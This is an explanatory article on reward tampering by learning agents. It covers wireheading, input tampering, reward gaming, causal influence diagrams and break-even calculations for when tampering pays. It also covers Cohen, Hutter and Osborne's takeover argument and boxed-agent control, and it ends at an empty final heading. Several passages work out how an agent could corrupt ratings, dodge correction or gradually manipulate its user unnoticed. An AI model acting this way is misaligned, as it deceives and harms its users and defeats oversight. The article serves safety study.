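# Reward tampering by learning agents, and whether asking the user before acting removes the incentive

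## How a learning agent is scored, and what tampering with the score means

Reward tampering is a failure that can arise in AI systems that learn from a score. Such a system, called an agent, tries actions, receives a number that represents how well it did, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher numbers. The number may come from a program, a sensor or a person filling in a form. An agent that can affect this source may score higher by corrupting it than by doing the task.

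A software assistant might handle one person's mail, calendar and shopping. Every Sunday that person, the user, rates the week from 1 to 10, and the learning procedure strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high rating. The assistant can raise its rating by being useful, by getting into the ratings file and changing a 6 to a 10, or by changing the user. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games, which makes the user's wishes easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. The user might never have agreed to this at the start, but by Sunday the games have changed the user who gives the rating. The learning procedure receives only the number, so it treats all three behaviours alike.

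### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents of this kind. At each time step the world is in some state, which for the assistant would include the unanswered mail, the calendar and the user's mood. The agent takes an action, such as sending a message. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called a reward. The agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy, and learning means changing the policy to get more reward over time.

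The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as five items, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

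A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, so an agent with a low γ gives little weight to later rewards. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent adds up its rewards. Suppose the assistant earns a 7 every week for routine work. It could instead spend one week reorganising the user's files, earning a 4 that week because little else got done and an 8 every week after that. Reorganising earns less in total over three weeks (20 points to 21) but more over five (36 to 35). With no fixed end, it earns more at a discount factor of 0.9 (76 to 70) and less at 0.5 (12 to 14). The weekly ratings are the same in each case, so the better choice depends on the horizon and the discount factor. Corrupting a score can also take effort now and bring reward later.

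A Markov decision process (MDP) assumes, among other things, that time passes in distinct steps and that the agent is free to choose. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) accept most of these assumptions as roughly true of the world. But they question the assumption that a designer can assign a reward to each state so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task.

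The state for a robot vacuum cleaner may only need to list the dirt and the furniture, but for an agent at work in the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest taking the state to be that of the entire universe. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, defines the environment as everything outside the agent, and the rewards come from the environment. This is harmless for a chess program, but it puts the ratings file and the user's state of mind among the things the assistant's actions can change.

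### Intended and observed reward

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward an agent sees always matches the true one, which Kumar and colleagues call the secure feedback assumption. Without this assumption, the intended reward, which is the score that would reflect the user's task, can differ from the observed reward, which is the score the agent actually receives and learns from.

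In the formal model, the true feedback passes through a corruption function before it reaches the agent, and the function's output depends on the state of the world. For the personal assistant, the true reward is how satisfied the user would be by the (idealised) standards they held before any manipulation. The corruption is any difference between that reward and the rating the user types in.

REALab, the simulated 3D world that goes with the model, has no separate reward channel. It stores the reward as the distance between two blocks along one axis, so the agent can corrupt the reward by pushing the blocks. Pushing one block corrupts the reading temporarily, while pushing the other, from which the distance is measured, corrupts it permanently.

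Researchers can compare the two rewards in a simulation because they wrote the task themselves. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a suite of small test environments, each with a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether it behaved as they wanted. Outside a simulation, there may be no practical way to compute such a function. Even if the function were perfect, its output would have to reach the agent through some channel, which the agent might be able to tamper with.

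### What an agent can corrupt

The reward process is everything that turns events in the world into the number the agent receives as its reward. Typically, sensors gather information and a program or trained model, called the implemented reward function, converts it into that number. The user often gives feedback that trains or corrects this function. Reward tampering means influencing any part of this process in a way that breaks the link between the observed reward and the intended task.

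The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer. An agent with access to that computer could rewrite the program or overwrite its output, which some authors call wireheading. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use it to set its own score. As a fully real example, they cite a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner placed electrodes in the pleasure centre of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that activated the electrodes so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep.

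Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so designers often train them on human feedback, which the agent can also corrupt. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to write its own, installing a reward function that always returns the maximum. The assistant that hooks its user on games corrupts the feedback by influencing the user. Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain that this is hard to prevent because people have to observe behaviour before they can judge it, so the behaviour can always affect their judgement. A person reads a post before liking it, for example, and a post that stirs up the reader may be more likely to get a like. The incentive to influence people exists even in a single exchange, though longer exchanges strengthen the effect. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing recommender systems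 manipulate people.

Even if nobody alters the reward function, it can score only the inputs it receives. A self-driving car with a faulty GPS receiver might learn to appear to be at its destination without driving there. That example is hypothetical, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising machine behaviour, describes a real one. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game, and set it the task of finding a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, which no earlier method had managed, but the researchers found that it was staying on the first level, where it hunted down a yellow mold and ate it. This made its character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen changed appearance at each step, and often one beside the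 agent came to look like the Oracle. That counted as success because the test checked only the symbol on the screen.

Holding a picture up to the camera is input tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the agent changes the relationship between the facts that matter to the task and what the reward function receives, beyond its intended range. An agent that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but this is within the intended range. The camera works correctly in both cases, so no physical description of it can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires knowing what the designer took the image to be evidence of.

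Real cases can also involve more than one part of the process. In another experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people compared pairs of video clips of a robot claw that was supposed to grasp objects, and their choices trained the reward function. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The misleading view caused people to misjudge the clips, and their mistakes then shaped the reward function. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

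### Tampering and exploiting a bad reward function

An agent can also collect reward it does not deserve without tampering with the reward process. In the best-known example, researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward because they assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there indefinitely. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

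The game counted the targets correctly, so the boat had not corrupted the score. The designers had chosen the wrong thing to count. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this reward gaming in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, and contrast it with the Super Mario bug, which could let an agent redefine the score.

Gaming and tampering need different fixes. Rewarding the boat for finishing the race would have stopped it from driving in circles. But a better reward function doesn't stop an agent that can replace it, and an agent with no incentive to tamper will still drive in circles if the function rewards that. The distinction is less clear when an agent tampers with the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues distinguish gaming from tampering in general, but they also describe input tampering as a kind of gaming, because the agent leaves the function unchanged and gives it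 false input.

In 2021 they thought reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously with their reward. That judgement is now out of date. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote their own reward functions, though they did so less than one percent of the time and after an artificial course of training.

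### Reading a causal influence diagram

Whether an agent has a reason to tamper depends on what it can affect and what affects its reward. A causal influence diagram shows both. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else of interest. A solid arrow means one thing can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

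The diagrams help to find instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the agent's observed reward. Influence runs only forwards along arrows, so influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, illustrate the test with Mr Jones, who wants green grass and decides whether to run his sprinkler. The sprinkler affects the grass, so the grass passes. Jones would also like to control the weather, but his sprinkler can't affect it, so the weather fails. The weather forecast affects the grass only through Jones's own decision, so he could only want it to be accurate. In general, if every causal path from a variable to the rewards passes through the agent's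 own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative.

In a diagram of the weekly assistant, paths run from its behaviour to the rating through the work it does, the ratings file and the user's tastes, so all three variables pass the test. If the assistant has no way to alter the file, the diagram has no arrow from its behaviour to the file, so altering the file cannot be an instrumental goal, however capable the assistant is.

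The test can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. An arrow means that one thing *can* depend on another, even if it actually doesn't. If the reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the graph still has a path through it, but the agent gains nothing by changing it. A different test on the same graph would not solve this. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that the path criterion is complete as well as sound for diagrams with a single decision. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that wherever a graph meets the criterion, one can choose the relationships so that the agent's reward depends entirely on the variable, and the variable only on the agent's decision. Distinguishing that case from a harmless one requires numerical information that the graph does not contain.

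A proof that an incentive is absent also depends on the diagram being correct. Leaving out the arrow from the assistant to the ratings file assumes that the assistant cannot affect the file, which may be false. The criterion shows only whether an incentive exists, not how strong it is. It can also mislead when several learning systems adapt to one another. For example, some agents consist of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor can behave as if it were trying to control the world even though it does not meet the single-agent criterion for an incentive to do so.

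### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their 2021 analysis with a gridworld, a toy environment in which the agent moves from cell to cell and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants the goal area to contain diamonds and no rocks.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Agent | Wall | Goal area | Goal area |
| 2 | | User | | | |
| 3 | | | Diamond | Rock | |
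| 4 | Rock parameter | | | | Rock |
| 5 | Diamond parameter | | | | |

The observed reward at time t is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area)

The two Θs are the reward parameters. Each is +1 or −1, and together they make up the implemented reward function. The user intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

What makes this gridworld useful is that the parameters sit on the board. When the agent stands on a parameter's tile, that parameter flips its sign. When the agent steps on the user tile, both parameters go to their intended values, as if the user had noticed a mistake and put it right. (An earlier version by Everitt and colleagues had no user; the agent changed the rules by pushing words around, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*.)

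The game begins with the parameters the wrong way round. Until something changes them, each rock in the goal area adds 1 to the observed reward at every step and subtracts 1 from the intended reward, while each diamond does the opposite. The agent starts with a wall on its right. It can move down, over the user, and receive the correction, or it can move left and walk around the user.

In the diagram for this world, the agent's first move can affect later rewards through the rocks and diamonds, as the user intends, and also through the parameters. The agent tampers if it walks around the user tile or steps on the parameter tiles, which the user is relying on it not to do. These moves count as tampering only because of what the tiles represent. Without the labels, the board is an ordinary MDP in which some cells change what the objects are worth, and nothing in its mathematics would count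 as tampering.

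## When corrupting the reward signal pays

Everitt and colleagues conclude from their diagram of the rocks-and-diamonds world that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. Such an agent maximises its total observed reward, whichever reward function is in force when each reward arrives.

In the diagram, the reward at time 2, R₂, depends on the state of the board, S₂, and on the reward parameters, Θ₂. The agent's first action, A₁, can affect both, so it can influence the reward in two ways:

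A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The user intends the agent to use only the first path, but both paths affect the same reward, and a standard agent will use either or both to increase it.

The optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. A rock and a diamond in the goal area together add 2 to its observed reward at every step but nothing to the intended reward, because the rock cancels out the diamond. On this board, the quickest way to set both parameters to +1 goes over the user tile and takes four moves, while going around it takes at least six. The agent steps down onto the user tile, which corrects both parameters, then walks down two more cells and steps left onto the rock parameter, which flips back to +1. An agent can therefore accept a correction and then undo the half that lowers its reward.

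Everitt and colleagues make the same claim about tampering with the reward function's inputs. In a second gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by covering all four tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area. But the agent sees through the same camera, so the fakes also hide the real board from it, which gives it some reason not to tamper. The incentive to tamper would be stronger if the reward function had a separate camera, because the agent could tamper with that one and still see where it was going.

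### How long tampering takes to pay

A path in a diagram doesn't show how much an agent would gain by using it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a paper on why capable agents might resist human override, concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The size of the gain depends on how much reward the agent gives up in order to tamper and how long it then receives the corrupted reward.

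Suppose honest work earns an agent 0.6 per step, and a corrupted signal would give it 1. Corrupting the signal takes 5 steps, during which the agent earns nothing. With n steps left, honest work brings in 0.6n and tampering brings in n − 5. Tampering earns more when

n − 5 > 0.6n, which means n > 12.5.

The agent misses out on 3 points during the five lost steps, then makes them up at 0.4 per step over the next 7.5 steps. With 12 steps left, honest work still earns slightly more (7.2 points to 7). With 13 steps left, tampering earns more (8 to 7.8), and with 100 left it earns much more (95 to 60).

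Tampering may also fail. If it succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt only wastes the 5 steps before the agent returns to honest work, then tampering yields more expected reward than honest work when more than 5 + 7.5/p steps remain. If the user instead shuts the agent down after a failed attempt, the agent gets no further reward, so tampering yields more only if p is above 0.6 and more than 5p/(p − 0.6) steps remain.

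| Chance of success | Break-even steps if failure costs 5 steps | Break-even steps if failure means shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 13.3 | 15 |
| 80% | 14.4 | 20 |
| 70% | 15.7 | 35 |
| 50% | 20 | never pays |
| 10% | 80 | never pays |

Tampering is worthwhile even with a very low chance of success if a failed attempt loses the agent little reward and the horizon is long enough. If failure means shutdown, the agent is giving up a certain reward of 0.6 per step for a chance at 1 per step, so tampering isn't worthwhile at any horizon unless its chance of success is above 60 percent. Letting the agent try again after a failure with only a small loss doesn't lower the break-even point, because an agent that fails there has too few steps left for a second attempt to be worthwhile.

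Discounting has a similar effect to a short horizon. If the task has no fixed end, tampering that is certain to succeed yields more discounted reward than honest work when γ⁵ > 0.6, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.903. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would slightly prefer honest work.

The incentive to tamper also depends on how much reward honest work earns. If honest work earns 0.2 per step, tampering breaks even after 6.25 steps, and at 0.9 it takes 50. An agent therefore has more to gain from corrupting the signal when its task is hard or its user rates strictly. If honest work already earned 1 per step, tampering would never yield more. Everitt and colleagues allow for an extreme version of this, in which the reward function gives the maximum in every state. This isn't much use as a remedy, because a user who gave the assistant a 10 every week would also remove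 its reason to work.

Once the agent has used its five steps, it has no reason to go back, since the corrupted signal gives more reward at every later step. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field's research problems, warns that an agent that finds an easy way to hack its reward "won't be inclined to stop". If a person supplies the reward, the agent may also have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

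### What an agent can learn from a corrupt signal

An agent that wanted the intended reward would have no use for a corrupted signal. But it would still have to work out what the intended reward was, and the signal might be its only evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied whether an agent can work out the intended reward from a signal that may be corrupted.

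Their model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, later became the basis of REALab. With a corruption function C, the agent in state s observes

R_observed(s) = C_s(R_true(s)).

In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits whenever the robot stands in the shower, and the robot receives the maximum reward. The corruption function C, which maps true reward to observed reward, turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged where the sensor works. The model also covers cases other than tampering. For example, the points the CoastRunners boat earns by circling count as corrupt because they differ from the reward the designers had in mind.

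The agent doesn't know the true reward function or the corruption function. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows both, and its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have in any world it might be in. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove that if both functions could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

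The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observations stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and the reward it collects in one is what it misses in the other. Suppose the robot always observes 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings are correct in one world, but in the mirror world the kitchen is really worth 1 and the shower 0. A robot that spends k of its 10 steps in the shower and the rest in the kitchen earns k in the first world and 10 − k in the second. It could have earned 10 in either, so it misses at least 5 in one of them, while the worst policy misses 10.

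More data would not help, because every observation is as likely in one world as in the other. If the robot initially assigns the mirror world a 30 percent probability, it will still assign it 30 percent after a million steps in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since unrestricted corruption removes any connection between the reward signal and the true reward. They therefore assume that the designers have made some states safe from corruption, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can never get trapped, that it can stay in any state, and that high true rewards are common among the risky states.

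Even these restrictions are not enough. The researchers considered one idealised agent that maximises expected observed reward and another that maximises expected true reward, using the signal only as evidence. They constructed a set of worlds that meets all the conditions, yet both agents' worst-case regret approaches 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 20 risky states, that limit is 0.95 out of a possible 1.

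The second agent's failure is more troubling, because that agent has the right goal. After exploring, it settles in whichever state its evidence favours. But its observations cannot rule out a world where that state is actually the worst and the state with the lowest reading is the best. Corrupting just two states is enough to give such a world identical readings.

Decoupled feedback helps because it lets the robot learn the reward of one state while it is in another, for example by hearing a story about the first state or getting a careful human evaluation of it. Without it, the robot learns the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken.

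Suppose there are two rooms and at most one of them corrupts the reward signal. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or one reading could be wrong and both rewards could be 0 or both 1. Now suppose the agent can check both rooms' rewards from each room, and both times it gets 0 for the first room and 1 for the second. The true rewards must then be 0 and 1, because any other answer would require both rooms to be corrupt.

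The agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the observations can be wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The average regret of the agent that pursues true reward then falls to zero. Asking the user questions is one possible way to get this feedback.

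The guarantee still needs a limit on corruption. If every state could be corrupt in the same way, the agent could not distinguish that from no corruption. A limit is plausible for a faulty sensor, whose errors depend on where the agent is, but less plausible for a user with a consistent blind spot, who may make the same mistake wherever the agent asks. Everitt and colleagues say that such human errors probably need different assumptions. The learning guarantee also requires a world without traps, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. The regret guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that maximises observed reward, because such an agent has no reason to leave the shower even after learning that the reading there is false.

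### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from reward will probably pursue the reward signal rather than the task its designers intended.

After a year of weekly ratings, one hypothesis the assistant could form is that its goal is to satisfy the user, and the ratings report how well it has done. Another is that its goal is to have high numbers in the ratings file. If nobody has ever altered the file, both hypotheses fit all 52 ratings equally well. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the assistant changed a 6 to a 10 itself. Cohen and colleagues describe this as an inability to separate a message from what it refers to. The agent may conclude that people were pleased by the sending of the reward, and no observation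 can refute this.

They use six assumptions to get from this ambiguity to a prediction:

1. An advanced agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its unknown environment. Its environment includes the source of its rewards, so it will consider both hypotheses.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the signal.
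4. An experiment to distinguish the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that we could not conceivably rule out by a theoretical argument.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to experiment. When the assistant changes the 6 to a 10, the learning procedure receives a 10, as the signal hypothesis predicts, so the agent has good reason to continue. The last two assumptions suggest that it could gain lasting control of its reward and that people would probably fail to stop it. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent.

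The experiment can be worthwhile even if the signal hypothesis is unlikely. In the earlier example, suppose that tampering certainly works if the hypothesis is true and earns nothing if it is false. An agent that gives the hypothesis a 10 percent chance then faces the same choice as one whose tampering has a 10 percent chance of success, so it gains by experimenting if more than 80 steps remain. At 1 percent, more than 755 steps must remain. A moderate bias against the signal hypothesis therefore only raises the number of remaining steps needed to make the experiment worthwhile.

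The argument depends more on the experiment having little downside for the agent. If the user would notice a failed experiment and shut the agent down, an agent that gave the signal hypothesis a 10 percent chance would never try it. The last two assumptions matter less for the incentive than for whether people can contain the agent. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the assumption about rich action sets doesn't apply to an AI that can take only a few restricted actions, though internet access could open up many more.

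But the argument depends most on the first assumption. Taken literally, that assumption is about what the agent knows, and the argument also needs the agent to use reward as evidence about what to pursue. An agent can have the knowledge without using reward this way. A person can understand exactly how pleasurable a drug would be and still refuse it, because they care about other things and expect the drug to change that. Similarly, an agent whose goals were already settled could know precisely where its rewards came from and have no interest in getting more of them.

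### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with reward usually won't produce an agent that mainly seeks reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably take the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. An agent can earn a great deal of reward in training without being a reward optimiser.

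Turner starts from the premise that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin, each press strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press doesn't strengthen any thoughts about it.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that aim to maximise it. A robot that already cares about clearing up rubbish also has a reason to avoid the reward button, since it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press again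 and leave the rubbish on the floor.

Mathematical proofs also show that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that the proofs' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) similarly proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent guaranteed to eventually become optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. An agent that avoids this has to give up the guarantee, and it may never try tampering.

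The objection is weaker for some kinds of agent than for others. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without using a model of the world to plan. Turner also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would take control of its own reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) mentions a counterargument by the essayist Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Reward is most clearly the target for an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, as the standard agent in the gridworld does.

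Training on many different tasks could also favour reward-seeking. Turner grants that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, thoughts about reward might help with both tasks, while maze-solving or sonnet-writing skills help with only one. Language models have also usually read about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner left this case open in 2022 and has since become less sceptical that such models could learn to seek reward.

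An agent that doesn't want reward could still tamper with it to protect its existing goals. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop others from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

The objection does not affect the impossibility theorem, which concerns what an agent can learn from a corrupt signal and so holds for every policy, whatever the agent pursues. It also leaves standing the claim that a standard agent may have an incentive to tamper, because that claim is explicitly about agents that maximise observed reward, and Turner disputes how often training produces them. The objection matters more for the argument of Cohen and colleagues, which predicts what advanced agents will do. Their argument still applies to an agent that plans and treats reward as evidence about its goal, but showing that training will produce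 such an agent requires a further argument.

Even an agent that doesn't seek reward can learn to tamper by accident. If it presses the button while exploring, training makes it more likely to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. How long the risk lasts depends on when the agent stops learning. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes agents whose training ends before deployment from those that keep learning as they act. The weekly assistant keeps learning, so a 10 that it accidentally wrote into the ratings file in week 30 could still change how it behaves in week 31.

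## Feedback that arrives at intervals

The agents in the formal models described so far receive a reward at every step, but the weekly assistant receives one only on Sunday, when the user may also correct an instruction. Here, a report is any rating or correction, and a period is the time between two reports.

If N ratings remain, the assistant maximises

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N.

Each rating depends on the work done that week, on the ratings file and on the user who fills it in. The work starts afresh every Monday, but if the assistant changed one of the user's tastes or beliefs in week 3, that change is still there in week 4.

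Besides doing its work well, the assistant has three openings between reports:

- It can corrupt the coming report, for example by editing the ratings file on Saturday night or hiding an unpaid bill until Monday.
- It can prevent or delay a correction. The agent in the rocks-and-diamonds world does this if it walks around the user tile, and the assistant could do it by filling the user's Sunday with appointments.
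- It can change the user who will give the later reports, as it does with the addictive games.

Hiding a bill raises one rating. If being corrected would reduce the assistant's reward, delaying the correction helps the assistant for as long as the delay lasts. If the assistant changes the user, the user may give higher ratings for as long as the assistant is in service, so the incentive to change the user depends heavily on how many future ratings the assistant takes into account.

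### How many ratings make influence worthwhile

Suppose a day of service adds 1 to the next rating, while a day spent making the user easier to please adds 0.2 to every remaining rating. With n ratings left, the day of influence is worth 0.2n, so it beats a day of service when

0.2n > 1, which means n > 5.

A day of influence adds 0.2 for each weekly rating that remains. With five ratings left, it is worth 1, the same as the alternative use of the day. With 52 left, it is worth 10.4. If the ratings have no fixed end and the assistant discounts each week by a factor γ, the day of influence is worth 0.2/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.8.

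The scale stops at 10, which limits how much influence is useful. Suppose a full week of service earns a 7. After 15 days of influence, every rating is 3 points higher, so the same week earns a 10. Over a year, an assistant that only serves collects 364 points, while one that spends its first 15 days on influence collects about 503. But the second assistant's first two ratings are 1.4 and 2.8, and a real user might well switch it off then.

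The assistant can avoid this risk while losing few points. If it spends one day a week influencing the user for the first 15 weeks, it still collects 484 points, and its rating never falls below 6.2. By week 6 its ratings are higher than honest service would have earned. To an observer, it seems to have started slightly badly and improved. If it spent 50 days in total on influence, the user would give it a 10 for no service.

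### Optimising one period at a time

A simple remedy is to have the assistant count only the next rating. A day of influence is then worth 0.2 and a day of service 1, so the assistant chooses service. But if a day of flattery adds 1.5 to the next rating, the assistant will choose flattery. In general, it chooses influence only when a day of it adds more than 1 to the next rating. The shorter horizon therefore removes the incentive to influence later ratings but not the next one.

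An assistant that looks only a few ratings ahead can also miss the later harm from flattery. Suppose the flattery adds 1.5 to the next rating but takes 0.2 off each rating after that, because the user grows tired of it. With three ratings left, the flattery adds 1.1 points in total, which is more than a day of service adds. With four left, it adds only 0.9, which is less, so here the assistant that looks further ahead behaves better.

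Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use these effects in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. A short horizon rules out influence that takes too many steps to carry out, and it leaves less time for slower influence to make up for the reward the agent gives up to exert it. But it also makes the agent ignore later losses. Their example is clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

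They also consider a simple class of models in which the agent can irreversibly switch the user from one set of preferences to another. They prove that if the agent could eventually get more reward per step from the changed user than it could ever average with the unchanged one, making the change becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. This holds however much reward the agent loses by making the change, because it loses that reward only once.

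Restricting the whole training process to one-period optimisation is harder than setting a discount factor to zero. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test of whether an agent's training has kept to this restriction. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a point to its immediate reward and subtracts a full point at the next step. An agent that optimises only its immediate reward should always defect, so cooperation is a sign that later rewards are shaping its behaviour.

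A standard learner with a discount factor of zero passed the test. The researchers then trained a population of such learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many populations now failed the test by learning to cooperate. No single learner looked ahead, but those that had cooperated at the previous step had better scores at selection. A lone learner could also fail. With a common method called Q-learning and a discount factor of zero, three of five runs kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The learner mostly repeated its last action, so its estimate of the value of cooperating now wrongly included the benefit of having cooperated before.

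The same thing could happen to the weekly assistant. If a company trained every assistant on one rating at a time, but each month replaced the worst-rated assistants with copies of the best-rated, it would tend to keep the ones whose users had become easier to please. In a simulated news recommender, Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection made predictions more accurate and made readers' interests drift faster and further.

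In one attempted fix, the learners rotated among several copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This reduced cooperation in the small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, but it didn't work well in the news recommender.

### The boxed agent

An agent might influence later reports through the outside world, by acquiring money, allies or control over the people who rate it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines one-period optimisation with physical confinement to make such plans useless to the agent.

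The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. It picks actions to maximise reward in only the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received every reward it was trying to maximise.

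For this to work, no information may leave the room during an episode, and nothing that happens outside afterwards may change the rewards already given. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the rewards are stored in the computer's memory. The agent might persuade the operator to start a process outside the room that later alters that memory. As with the ratings file, if nobody has altered the memory, the agent can't tell from experience whether its reward is what the operator gave or what the computer has stored. So the agent has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward, and even a secure room doesn't guarantee that it will.

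Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour world models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which the episode's rewards depend on the agent's effects outside the room uses more memory than the true model, because it has to track both the room and the outside world. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

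The theorem guarantees this only eventually, with no bound on how long it takes. For the time before that, there is only an informal argument that the agent will learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The algorithm also requires far too much computation to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

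The confinement removes the agent's incentive to influence the operator's later reports, since the agent gains nothing from a changed operator in the next episode. It doesn't protect the operator during the current episode. An agent asked to solve a problem has an incentive to give a convincing solution, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether it is. Cohen and colleagues think people can recover from this failure. The operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the proposal, and become better judges over time. The agent might also threaten harm outside unless it gets a high reward, but it would need the operator to carry out the threat, and the operator could do nothing.

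None of this transfers easily to the weekly assistant. Its job is to send mail, buy things and arrange meetings, so it acts on the outside world and on its user throughout the period.

### Which version of the user should count

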